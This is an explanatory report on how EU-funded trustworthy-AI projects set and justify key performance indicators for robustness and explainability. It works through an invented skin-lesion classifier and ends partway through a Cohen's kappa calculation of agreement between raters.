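# Measuring Robustness and Explainability in Trustworthy-AI Projects: Indicators, Benchmarks and Their Pitfalls

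## What publicly funded AI projects are asked to report

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research and innovation programme for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission publishes calls describing the work it wants, and groups of universities, companies and public bodies apply. The winners carry out the work over several years and report on it as they go. Part of the money goes to trustworthy AI, meaning artificial intelligence that people can rely on and hold to account. Robustness and explainability come up repeatedly in these calls. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. Explainability is the degree to which a person can find out why a system produced a given result.

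The Commission asks projects that promise robustness or explainability to show their progress through key performance indicators (KPIs). A KPI is a measure that a project commits to report, with a baseline, a target, a date and a stated way of measuring. The Commission leaves applicants to work out how to turn robustness or explainability into something that people can count, score or judge, which is most of the difficulty in writing a KPI.

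### The wording of the calls

The EU call *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, number HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-02, closed in September 2024. In the call text on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, the Commission expects every proposal to include ways of demonstrating progress, "with qualitative and quantitative KPIs, benchmarking and progress monitoring", but gives no further instructions on measurement. Benchmarking here means testing a system on a fixed set of tasks or data that other teams also use, and monitoring means repeating the measurements while the project runs.

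The Commission describes its other requirements in qualitative terms. Explanations should be "adequate, meaningful and complete" where relevant. Systems should work reliably in real-world conditions and recognise when those conditions no longer hold. Better robustness and explainability should come with "an acceptable loss in accuracy and efficiency". This phrase is the closest the text comes to a threshold, because with it the Commission concedes that a more robust system may give more wrong answers on ordinary inputs. But the Commission does not state how large a loss it would accept, and it names no metric or benchmark.

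The 2021 call, CORDIS's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, has almost the same sentence but adds demonstrators, which are working versions of a system that a project shows on a practical task. It is also more demanding, since performance should be "guaranteed/verifiable", with "corresponding confidence levels", but it again gives no figure for the level to be guaranteed. A copy of the call from Ideal-ist, a network of advisers to applicants, includes the expected outcomes, one of which is AI built on "smarter, safer, secure, resilient, accurate, robust, reliable and dependable solutions". A reviewer would have trouble testing for resilience separately from dependability.

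The 2021 call does set a target technology readiness level (TRL), a grade from 1 to 9 for how far a technology has come from idea to use. Projects should reach TRL 4 to 5 by their end. The 2024 call has the same target, although the CORDIS versions give the impression that the two calls differ on this. Its fuller copy, Ideal-ist's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, includes the target and adds a starting point of TRL 2 to 3. The European Commission's *Technology readiness levels (TRL)* (2014), written for the previous programme, defines level 2 as a formulated concept, level 3 as an experimental proof of concept, level 4 as a technology validated in the laboratory and level 5 as a technology validated in a relevant environment. Horizon Europe defines the scale in its own general annexes and uses it to position proposals and projects, according to Ufuk Avrupa's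 *TRL assessment tool guide*.

A TRL grades the setting in which a team has validated its technology, not the technology's robustness. Moving from the laboratory to a hospital ward does make a test harder to pass, but the short definitions of the levels include no pass mark. Two systems can therefore both be at TRL 5 even if one fails on one in ten inputs and the other on one in a hundred, as long as each met the criterion its own developers set.

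In 2025 the Commission turned to general-purpose AI, meaning models, such as large language models, that handle many different kinds of task. CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks (RIA) (AI/Data/Robotics Partnership)* again asks projects for KPIs, benchmarking and monitoring, and adds that they should take part in international evaluation contests and present use-cases that demonstrate a concrete potential benefit. Evaluation is also now the subject of the research. Projects are to produce example benchmark tests and make them available to model providers and policymakers, because the Commission believes traditional evaluation methods often miss much of what such models can do.

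There is a decent reason for leaving the numbers out. One call can bring in a rescue robot and a tool for investment advice, and no single threshold would make sense for both. The price is that each applicant picks the yardstick by which others will later judge the project. Applicants also pick it under pressure. The evaluation results that Ideal-ist reproduces for the 2024 call show 131 proposals, of which 92 cleared the quality threshold and three won funding. The cut-off was 15 points, the top mark, and fourteen proposals scored 14 or more. Under such odds a modest target may look like a weakness in the application, which is probably not the best condition for writing an honest one. (Consortia must also take part in an open innovation challenge on the two properties, so at least some of their results should meet a common task.)

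### An invented project and the vocabulary it needs

A small example makes the terms concrete. The following project is invented, and so are all its numbers.

Two hospitals and a university win a three-year grant to improve a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions as malignant (cancerous) or benign (harmless). In the application, they promise that the program will be "more robust and better explained" by the end of the grant.

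The program is a trained model, which means its behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. The developers supply thousands of photographs with their correct diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly agree with the diagnoses. A model that sorts inputs into categories in this way is called a classifier. Agreement on the training photographs proves little, because the model may have picked up peculiarities of those pictures that will not recur in new patients. The developers therefore keep 1,000 photographs with known diagnoses out of training and use them as the test set.

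Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all test cases

At the start of the project the model classifies 870 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, an accuracy of 87%. The test set contains 800 benign lesions and 200 malignant ones, so a program that answered "benign" to everything would reach 80%, only seven points lower, and miss every cancer. An average can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. CORDIS's *AI risk tests expose hidden flaws in generative AI*, an article on AI testing that includes a case from recruitment, warns of performance that seems acceptable on average but breaks down within specific groups.

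All 1,000 test photographs come from the two hospitals' clinic cameras. The team then obtains another 1,000, with the same proportion of malignant lesions, from a third hospital where staff take pictures with their phones. The model gets 740 right, so its accuracy has fallen from 87% to 74%, and no one could have predicted this from the first figure. The fall is evidence about robustness to this particular change of camera and hospital. Blurred pictures, skin tones that were rare in the training data, or pixels altered to fool the model would give different numbers. "More robust" therefore has a definite meaning only once the project specifies which change it means. For systems that work with text, the change may be as slight as a new wording. The same CORDIS article describes generative tools that look reliable in a simple benchmark but fail once real users phrase their requests differently.

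An explanation is anything meant to tell a person why the model gave its answer. In the invented project, it is a heat map, a coloured layer over the photograph that marks the areas that most influenced the result. "Better explained" is harder to define than "more robust". The test set has an answer key for diagnoses, but nobody has one for heat maps, because the developers do not know beforehand which parts of the picture the model relied on. The phrase could also mean either that the map represents the model's workings more accurately or that dermatologists find it more useful, and a map can improve in one of these ways without improving in the other.

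People who write about evaluation tend to use metric, benchmark, baseline, target and KPI loosely. The table shows how they differ, using the invented project as the example.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | A rule that turns observations of a system into a number | Accuracy: the share of photographs that the model classifies correctly |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring procedure, shared so that different systems can be tested alike | A public collection of lesion photographs with diagnoses and scoring rules |
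| Baseline | The system and score against which a project measures progress | The model as it stands in month 1, with 74% on the phone photographs |
| Target | The value that a project commits to reach by a certain date | 82% by month 36 |
| KPI | A measure that a project commits to report, with a baseline, a target, a date and a stated way of measuring | Accuracy on the third hospital's 1,000 phone photographs, from 74% in month 1 to 82% in month 36, with the same photographs and scoring each time |

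Accuracy is a metric, and becomes a KPI only when the project commits to a target for it. The third hospital's photographs are a test set, and would become a benchmark if the hospital released them with scoring rules for other teams to use. A sentence in an application such as "we will evaluate our system on public benchmarks" contains no KPI, because it sets no target. The Commission also wants qualitative KPIs, which rest on judgement. In this project, one could be a dermatologist panel's verdict on whether the heat maps are fit for use in a consultation, with a commitment to what verdict the project aims for and by when.

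### What real projects promise

Real projects are less tidy than the invented one. In June 2026 the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages grants of this kind, presented six of its projects ahead of a workshop under the title "Robust and trustworthy AI is not one-size-fits-all". Three of the six in HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) give an idea of how much the projects vary.

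According to Karlstad University's *New research project on trustworthy and human-centric AI* (2025), TRUMAN is one of three projects on robust, safe and reliable AI that started in the summer of 2025 with a combined €21.4 million of EU money. The researchers first design new attacks on their own systems and then develop protections against them. Their four test cases are household data for market research, a detector of phishing websites, a model that spots fraudulent transactions by bank employees, and a chatbot for patients with Parkinson's disease. For explainability, they plan at least two rounds of user studies. TRUMAN's *Objectives* specifies only "appropriate metrics" for judging the combined result.

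TURING's teams build models that imitate physical systems such as turbulence and weather, for use in nuclear energy, high-energy physics and meteorology. AIXPERT is a platform of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). It is meant to make other AI models explainable, whatever their internal design. Its pilots range from healthcare and recruitment to the creative industries, and according to CORDIS's *Building trustworthy, explainable and accountable AI across models*, the consortium will also develop its own framework for assessing trustworthiness.

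The projects differ in what they mean by robustness. For TRUMAN it covers security, privacy and fairness. TURING's description in CORDIS's *AI models for scientific and engineering applications* lists poor generalisation (failure on tasks unlike those in training), bias, ethical concerns and inaccuracy as "issues of robustness". RobustifAI is a €9.3 million project that TU Wien Informatics describes as one of the three winners among the 131 proposals, and its CORDIS entry divides robustness into technical, operational and user robustness. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald et al., 2024) distinguishes six requirements for trustworthy AI. It groups robustness with accuracy but gives fairness and privacy their own separate headings, so much of what TRUMAN might report as progress in robustness would count there as progress on other requirements.

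Some consortia treat the choice of indicators as a research result. AITHENA, a project on automated driving, promises in CORDIS's *AI-based CCAM* a reference report that will include definitions of KPIs for trusted AI features. FAITH, which runs pilots in seven fields from underwater drones to active ageing, has the largest set of indicators. Its report for January 2024 to June 2025, CORDIS's *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans towards the optimization of trustworthiness*, announces a framework with over 50 trustworthiness metrics and indicators. The summary confirms that the deliverables arrived on schedule, but it gives no measured value for any indicator and no other evidence of how trustworthy the systems were, which is understandable because the pilots had only just begun.

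EXTRA-BRAIN, which had reached the same stage, develops neural networks (models made of many simple connected units) that imitate the brain more closely than usual, for finance, telecommunications and search-and-rescue robots. In CORDIS's *Explainable Trustworthy brain-like AI for Data Intensive Applications*, the researchers write that they have developed and evaluated these networks to demonstrate robustness, among other things. The summary contains no score and no description of the changes the networks had to withstand. Public summaries are short, and the figures may well be in the scientific publications the team refers to. The researchers also intend to propose a new benchmark for computer vision in rescue robotics, where they see rapidly growing demand for public data.

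## What a sound indicator has to state

GuardAI is a Horizon Europe project on AI that runs directly on vehicles and drones, where an attacker may try to fool the sensors. In the summary of *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) claim "significantly improved robustness" against such attacks. The summary covers the team's work on camera and laser-sensor systems. It omits what the systems had to keep doing, how strong the attacks were and how large the improvement was. The experiments come in later chapters, but a KPI has room for only about one sentence, so its writer has to know which details are essential.

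### The parts of a robustness claim

According to Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, anyone who tests robustness has to specify five things. In the invented skin-lesion project they would be:

- the system assessed, which could be the classifier alone or the whole phone app that contains it
- the behaviour required, such as sorting lesions correctly into malignant and benign
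- the condition changed, here the move from clinic cameras to phone cameras at a third hospital
- the test procedure, meaning which photographs the team uses and how it scores them
- the acceptance criterion, the threshold a result must meet for the claim to count as supported

The system to be tested needs to be chosen carefully. An app may crop and compress a photograph before the model receives it, so a test that feeds the original files to the model leaves out those steps. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that failures can arise from the way components interact, so a test of the model alone may not support a conclusion about the whole system. The test condition needs similar care. In their example, a classifier has to keep a minimum accuracy when testers add random noise of a stated severity to its images. Passing that test does not show how accurate the classifier is on foggy images.

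These five parts are the groundwork for a larger study of what a robustness audit should cover. The researchers found 2,890 records in the literature, kept 74, and derived 43 requirements from those 74. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. The practitioners' comments also led to a 44th requirement, on outside components and suppliers. The agreement is reassuring but doesn't show much, since few professionals would object that an audit should define its scope. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits.

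In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but sets no threshold. They start from the intuition that small changes in a robust model's input cause only small changes in its output. This is too abstract to test without specifying which changes, which outputs and how small. They therefore separate robustness "of what", the aspect of performance that has to remain stable, from robustness "to what", the disturbances the system has to withstand.

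The performance measure needs as much thought as the disturbance, as two examples from Tamponi and colleagues show. For a filter that selects videos for children, they would put precision first, which is the share of selected videos that are harmless, even if the filter also blocks some acceptable ones. A shop trying to detect shoplifters may prefer high recall, which is the share of actual shoplifters that the system catches, and accept false alarms. A disturbance could leave precision intact but sharply reduce recall, so the same system would look robust or fragile depending on which of the two its developers report.

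The calls for proposals also use words such as "robust" and "resilient" together, though these qualities can be measured separately. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) propose measures of both for AI agents that manage congestion on a power grid. In a simulator, they disturb the information an agent receives but leave the grid unchanged. They measure robustness by how stable the agent remains and how much the disturbance affects its reward (its score for running the grid well). They measure resilience by how the agent recovers.

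All of this comes before anyone picks a metric. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, a guide to evaluating machine-learning models, makes metric design the sixth of seven steps, after the expected behaviour, the test data and the criteria. The last step combines the criteria into a "Trust-KPI" for each property, which is a summary score but not yet a KPI in the sense used here.

### Construct validity and reliability

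A claim can have all five parts and still rest on a poor measurement. The measure may have low construct validity (the degree to which it captures the property it is meant to measure) or low reliability (the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree).

Suppose the skin-lesion team has no phone photographs yet, so it tests the model on clinic photographs darkened by computer. The model gets 85% of them right on every run, because neither the pictures nor the model change, so the measure is perfectly reliable. But phone photographs also differ in focus, angle and compression, and on real ones the model gets 74%. The 85% may be a fine measure of robustness to dim light, but it is eleven points too high as a measure of robustness to phone cameras.

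Now suppose the team does have real phone photographs but tests the model on only 50 new ones each month to save the dermatologists' time. Validity is much less of a worry because these are the right pictures. But with so few, chance can easily move the score by ten points. The KPI might rise from 68% to 80% even if the model hasn't changed.

A team can check reliability by repeating the test, but validity requires an argument for why success in the test should mean success in use, and researchers often fail to supply a good one. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how developers define what they want to measure, choose tasks and score answers, and these weaknesses undermine the claims based on the scores. Only about 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty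 estimates or statistical tests.

In 2024, *BetterBench* by Anka Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found large differences in quality. Most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance, and most made their results hard to replicate. Some may have improved since. But an applicant who writes a well-known benchmark into a KPI still has to explain why its tasks resemble the intended use.

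### Rewriting "20% more robust"

Suppose the hospitals' application had promised that "the model will be 20% more robust". The model's starting accuracy is 74% on phone photographs and 87% on clinic ones, so the promise could mean at least four things.

| Reading of "20%" | Calculation | Accuracy on phone photographs | Extra correct answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points more | 74 + 20 | 94% | 200 |
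| 20% relative gain in accuracy | 74 × 1.20 | 88.8% | 148 |
| 20% fewer errors | 100 − (26 × 0.80) | 79.2% | 52 |
| 20% smaller gap between clinic and phone | 87 − (13 × 0.80) | 76.6% | 26 |

The most demanding reading of the target requires almost eight times as many extra correct answers as the easiest. The first two readings would require the model to do better on phone photographs than it now does on clinic ones, which is hardly plausible. Someone who has to show in month 36 that the project kept its promise will prefer the reading that requires a smaller gap between the two accuracies. But the team can also shrink the gap by making the model worse on clinic photographs. If clinic accuracy fell to 84.4% and phone accuracy stayed at 74%, the project would meet its target without improving anything.

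A full KPI removes the ambiguity. This one keeps the target of 82% from the invented project.

| Part | What the KPI states |
|---|---|
| System | The lesion classifier, together with the app's cropping and compression |
| Condition changed | Phone photographs from the third hospital instead of clinic photographs from the first two |
| Data | The same 1,000 photographs each time, one per patient, with 200 malignant and 800 benign lesions; nobody uses them for training or for choosing between versions |
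| Metric | Accuracy |
| Baseline | 74% in month 1 |
| Target and date | At least 82% in month 36 |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval, about 2.4 points either way at 82% |
| Guard indicators | Clinic accuracy of at least 86% (87% in month 1); at least 150 of the 200 malignant lesions found in the phone photographs (150 in month 1) |
| Acceptance criterion | The score reaches the target and both guards hold |

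The confidence interval allows for chance in which patients ended up in the test set. If the model gets 820 photographs right, the interval runs from 79.6% to 84.4%. The team has to decide in advance whether the 82% threshold applies to the score, as it does here, or to the lower end of the interval. The second option is stricter because the model would need about 843 correct answers to pass. The interval also assumes independent cases, which is one reason to use a single photograph per patient.

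A guard indicator is a measure that must not get noticeably worse while the team works towards its main target. The guard on clinic accuracy sets the Commission's "acceptable loss in accuracy" at one percentage point. Owotogbe and colleagues list other properties that can suffer when developers make a system more robust, including efficiency, explainability, fairness and privacy. A project should probably guard only the one or two that its own methods put at risk, because each extra guard makes a chance failure more likely.

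The guard on malignant lesions is needed because accuracy is a poor measure of this task. A model could reach 82% by recognising 780 of the 800 benign lesions and only 40 of the 200 malignant ones. It would then miss 160 cancers, compared with 50 for the month-1 model. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) use melanoma detection to make the same point in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*. Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, although a false alarm means an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a missed melanoma can leave a patient untreated. With only 200 malignant cases, the guard is imprecise (its interval is about six points either way), so the team should also agree beforehand what to do if a model narrowly fails it.

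"Better explained" has no unit, so the team first has to pick a property to measure. Say it picks faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. For each phone photograph, a program covers the tenth of the picture that the heat map marks as most influential and records how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. It then does the same with a random tenth. If the heat map carried no information, the marked tenth would cause the larger fall in about half the photographs, so the baseline is 50%.

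The KPI could then be that the marked area causes the larger fall in 80% of the 1,000 photographs by month 36, up from 60% in month 1. The target would have an interval of about 2.5 points either way and the same guard on clinic accuracy. One could object to the test's validity, because a photograph with a blank patch is unlike anything in the model's training data. The hospitals would need a separate KPI to find out whether dermatologists make better decisions with the map.

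### A published list of KPIs

Outsiders cannot always see a project's indicators. The evaluation plan for a project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control has 62 KPIs and 12 scenarios, but CORDIS's summary, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, does not list them. TRUSTY, a project whose work includes monitoring taxiways and runways, has a robustness report, but CORDIS offers only a short version that omits anything the partners might still publish or patent.

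*Testing and evaluation methodology for AI-driven CCAM systems* (Arnautovic, Bassoumi and colleagues, 2024) sets out 24 KPIs for AITHENA, the project on automated driving, in a table with a description and a target for each. (CCAM stands for connected, cooperative and automated mobility.) The table has no columns for baseline, date or uncertainty, though readers can guess the dates because the project works in two cycles, one ending at mid-term and the other at the end of the project.

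The KPI that comes closest to a complete robustness claim concerns ordinary software more than AI. The delay in communication between the vehicle's software components should grow by less than 10% when other programs compete for the processor and the network. To test this, the team first measures the delay in a controlled environment, then floods the network with traffic and adds competing tasks. The KPI and its test together specify the system, behaviour, changed condition, baseline and criterion. They don't specify how heavy the traffic is or whether the 10% applies to the average delay or the worst one, which matters a good deal in a moving car.

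The KPIs for detecting pedestrians are defined more loosely. One has a target of at least 95% "detection accuracy", but its description mentions the detection rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, and a system can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. Another KPI requires the system to handle dynamic scenarios, such as pedestrians who suddenly change their movements, "with at least 90% accuracy". This could mean 90% of video frames, of pedestrians or of entire scenarios. A system may be quite safe if it loses sight of a pedestrian in one frame out of ten, but not if it misses one pedestrian in ten entirely.

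The KPI for explanations is that at least 60% of users find the interface helpful. Arnautovic and colleagues name engineers, end users and certification authorities as audiences for the pedestrian system, but the KPI does not specify which of them, or how many, will take part in the usability tests. People can also find an explanation helpful when it misrepresents the model. A further KPI requires model cards and data cards (short fact sheets about a model or dataset) for all deployed models, and "explainable layers" for the key ones. An auditor could check in an afternoon whether the cards exist, but this would not show whether they help anyone understand the model better.

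Some of the targets require almost nothing. One part of the system estimates how competent another part is in the current situation, and the KPI requires only a positive correlation between this estimate and actual performance, so a correlation of 0.01 would pass. For the average time gap between vehicles, the target column contains only the remark that a larger gap is safer and a smaller one more efficient. This acknowledges the trade-off, but a project cannot meet or miss it. Still, the list dates from January 2024 and was groundwork for later tests, and committing to numbers in public at that stage deserves some credit.

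### How to justify a target

AITHENA gives no reason for most of the numbers in its list. The target for processing speed is an exception, because the software has to handle data faster than the slowest sensor delivers them. That requirement follows from what the system has to do, so it needs no support from the literature. A team should look for this kind of reason first, but often there isn't one.

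Failing that, a team can compare its system with something else. For AITHENA's component that predicts where other road users will go, Arnautovic and colleagues tie the target to the results of the best open-source methods available at validation time. This keeps the target up to date in a fast-moving field, but it also lets the team choose the comparison methods late, when it may already know which ones it can beat. The KPI should therefore include a rule for selecting them.

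The comparison can also be with a non-AI method. In CENTRIC's *KPIs, KVIs, testing methodologies and benchmarking* (2025), the partners set KPIs and targets for each technology they developed and compared it with both AI and non-AI methods. For the skin-lesion project, the crudest non-AI method is to always answer "benign", which scores 80% on the phone photographs, compared with 74% for the month-1 model.

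The model looks better once the errors have different weights. In month 1 it misses 50 cancers and raises 210 false alarms, whereas the rule misses all 200 cancers and raises no false alarms. If one missed cancer counts as much as *U* false alarms, the total harm is:

model: 50*U* + 210

"always benign": 200*U*

The model does less harm when 150*U* is greater than 210, so when *U* is above 1.4. Most doctors would presumably put *U* far higher. The team could set its target on this weighted total instead of on accuracy, but it would have to state its value of *U* and who chose it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using such a factor assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which not everyone accepts.

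Human performance is another possible yardstick, but the level required depends on the job the system will do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. If the system is to replace those check-ups, they argue, it has to perform better than the dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. Someone also has to decide whether to compare it with the average doctor or the best one. When the system does something nobody did before, there is no existing performance to match, so the team has to work out what harm its errors could do and whether that harm is acceptable. Tamponi and colleagues likewise let the tolerable loss of performance depend on the setting, allowing less where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions.

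The hospitals could justify their 82% by asking a panel of dermatologists to diagnose the same 1,000 phone photographs. If the panel averages 81%, a target of 82% means that the model should do slightly better than a specialist who sees only the picture. The panel's results might also show that one of the guards is too lax. If the dermatologists find 170 of the 200 malignant lesions, it is hard to justify requiring the model to find only 150.

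Applicants usually have to promise a target before they have measured anything. A reasonable solution is to specify in the application the metric, the data and the rule for setting the target, and to add the number once the baseline and the panel's results are available, but before anyone starts to improve the model. Reviewers can then check that the team did not choose the number to fit its results, and they have a reason to accept a modest target.

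## Indicators that rest on judgement

In a qualitative KPI, a project promises that named people will reach a particular verdict on the system by a certain date, judging it against a written standard. When the project describes how it will measure the KPI, it has to state who the judges are, what they look at and what each possible verdict means.

If an accepted metric exists, it is usually a better choice than judgement because anyone can repeat the calculation. Kowald et al. think metrics can work for technical requirements such as robustness, but find that human-centred requirements often need an assessment that also weighs ethical, legal and cultural factors. Even a robustness claim can involve questions that no accepted metric covers, such as whether a warning is clear enough for a nurse to act on.

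Judgement can also reveal failures that nobody anticipated. Suppose that, in the invented skin-lesion project, a dermatologist notices that many heat maps highlight the ruler that clinic staff lay next to a lesion. None of the team's tests involved rulers, so no score would have revealed this. Documentation needs human judges too. A readability formula can grade the sentences of a user guide, but a general practitioner has to judge whether the guide would help GPs decide when to ignore the app.

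Some KPIs presented as qualitative are really opinions or counts of activities. "The partners are satisfied with the explanations" is an opinion, since nobody has stated what would have made them dissatisfied. "Three workshops held" is a count of activities, and the project would meet it even if every participant thought the heat maps were useless. In CORDIS's summary of AI4TRUST, a project on detecting disinformation, the researchers report three evaluation rounds with 206 end users, as well as interviews about trust and explainability. The figure of 206 would be the same whether or not the users understood the platform's warnings. A KPI would have to measure what the users concluded, such as how many fact-checkers could explain why the platform had flagged a video.

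### The EU's checklist

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is a questionnaire that organisations use to assess their own AI systems. It comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the European Commission set up in 2018. The questionnaire covers seven requirements. One is technical robustness and safety, and another is transparency, which includes explainability. Most of the questions are yes-or-no questions about what the organisation has done. The group recommends that a team including developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system answer them. The team may also include outsiders.

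On robustness, the group asks, among other things, whether the organisation has assessed possible attacks, tested its fallback plans and set up a procedure for results in which the system has low confidence. It also asks whether the organisation has a way to tell when a change to the system calls for a new robustness review. Its only two questions on explainability are whether the organisation has explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continuously surveys them on whether they understand. The group accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For those cases it suggests other measures, such as keeping decisions traceable and being open about what the system can do.

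An online version turns the answers into a list of recommendations and a chart with a score for each requirement. Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* warns that the results rest on the organisation's own assessment and are meant only to identify areas for improvement. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the requirements. A KPI such as "raise our ALTAI robustness score from 2 to 4" would therefore use the chart for a purpose its makers disclaim.

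Defining progress as closing a particular gap is safer. If the skin-lesion team has no procedure in month 1 for low-confidence results, it could commit to having one by month 18 and attaching a report of a test in which staff used it.

Evaluators can also combine ALTAI with measurements. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues (2025) use it for the legal and ethical part of evaluating health AI systems, alongside computed scores and users' assessments. They insist that the parts follow a set order, because a doctor's trust in an explanation is irrelevant if the explanation misrepresents the model.

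### Grades from A to G

VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, wanted to make AI products easy for people to compare, so it took the energy labels on household appliances as its model, with grades from A to G (VDE, 2022). *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), also known as VDE SPEC 90012, sets out the method.

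VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, which are four steps from an abstract aim to something a rater can check. For explainability they run as follows:

- The value is transparency.
- One of its criteria is intelligibility.
- One indicator for intelligibility is the degree of explainability that the system offers.
- The observables are descriptions of what a rater would find at each grade. At A, users can follow the whole logic of the system through an interface. At B, they can follow the reasons for a single output. At D, only experts can make use of the available explanations, and only after the fact. At G, there is no known way to interpret the system.

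The rater records the grade whose description fits, and a project progresses by moving to a higher grade, such as from D to B. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grade, so a project has to choose its own target. It should also name its raters.

The descriptions vary in quality. For the indicator on robustness to distribution shift (a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use), only A, B, C and G have descriptions. An A requires a system that tracks changes in its environment and can adapt to them. B is a "relaxation" of this in which the system copes "reasonably". Two raters could easily disagree about what is reasonable, so a team would do better to attach a test result, such as the 74% on phone photographs.

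Other indicators grade the process rather than its result. An interface can earn an A if its designers used feedback from users and affected people, and a C if they did not. Involving these people probably helps, but the grade does not depend on how many users understood the finished interface.

To grade a criterion, the rater converts each indicator's grade to a number, from 0 for A to 6 for G, and rounds the average. Intelligibility has four indicators, including whether explanations suit the people affected. If that indicator gets a G and the other three get As, the average is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, or a C. The skin-lesion app could thus get a respectable grade for intelligibility even if its explanations were unsuited to patients. For some indicators, a G lowers the whole criterion to G, but this rule applies to none of these four. A project should commit to grades on individual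 indicators, so that averaging cannot hide a low grade.

### Writing an anchored scale

The A-to-G grades are an anchored rating scale, in which every level has a description of what the rater should see. On a 1-to-4 scale without such descriptions, one person's 3 may be another's 2. Teams can write their own scales for properties that published schemes cover badly.

One such property is whether the system tells its user when it is outside its limits. ALTAI includes a question on whether developers have a way to inform users of limitations, and Hauschke and Hildebrandt grade how fully developers document the intended operating conditions and for whom. A team could do well on both and still have an app that diagnoses a photograph too blurred to use without warning the user. The following scale rates what the app shows on the screen.

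| Level | What the rater sees when a case is outside the system's stated limits |
|---|---|
| 1. No warning | The system gives its result as usual, and neither the screen nor the user guide mentions the limit. |
| 2. General warning | The user guide or a standing notice mentions the limit, but nothing on the screen changes for this case. |
| 3. Specific warning | A warning about this case appears before the user can act on the result, but without a reason or a next step. |
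| 4. Specific warning with reason and next step | The warning also names the limit (such as "photo out of focus") and what to do about it (such as "take it again" or "refer to a dermatologist"). |

The hospitals could collect 20 photographs outside the app's stated limits and 20 within them. Two raters from outside the project would look at the app's screen for each photograph and give every out-of-limits case a level. The baseline might be three cases out of 20 at level 3 or above in month 1, and the target 16 out of 20 in month 36. An app that displays a warning every time would get excellent ratings on these cases, so the KPI could also allow warnings on no more than two of the photographs within the limits.

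Each number in this KPI is a tally of judgements. The team should report how many cases are at each level rather than an average, because the levels are not equal steps. An average of 2.5 could mean that half the cases have a bare warning of their own, or that a quarter have a very good one and the rest have none.

### Expert review and interviews

A scale works only if the team already knows what to look for. In a structured expert review, specialists from outside the project all receive the same material and questions, and can also raise other concerns. They write down their verdicts and reasons before discussing them, so that the most senior person does not decide for everyone. The record consists of the individual verdicts, any changes after the discussion, and a list of problems ranked by severity.

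The dermatologist who noticed the rulers would put them on that list. The team could then cover the rulers in a sample of photographs and measure whether the diagnoses change, which turns an unexpected finding into a robustness test. Progress might mean that a second panel finds that all the serious problems from the first review have been fixed. A target of "fewer problems found" would be a mistake, because the easiest way to meet it is to invite less attentive reviewers.

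Interviews are more suitable for finding out how people understand an explanation. Two researchers independently code each transcript, labelling passages according to a written list of themes, and the project reports how many interviewees raised each theme. In month 6, nine of 12 general practitioners might say that the red part of the heat map is the cancerous part, when it is the part that most influenced the model. If only two of 12 new interviewees believe this in month 30, after a redesign, the team has evidence of progress. But interviewees can sound well informed and still make poor decisions, so testing their decisions requires an experiment with users.

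### Checking that the judges agree

All these methods depend on different judges reaching similar verdicts on the same material. Suppose two raters each judge 100 of the skin-lesion app's explanations as adequate or inadequate, with these results:

| | Rater B: adequate | Rater B: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: adequate** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Rater A: inadequate** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
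| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 explanations out of 100, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But both raters call most explanations adequate, so they would often agree even if they paid no attention to what was in front of them. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If each rater gave out verdicts at random but kept to the same 80% and 20%, both would say "adequate" in 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 of cases and "inadequate" in 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Their agreement by chance would be 0.68. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually achieved:

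kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375

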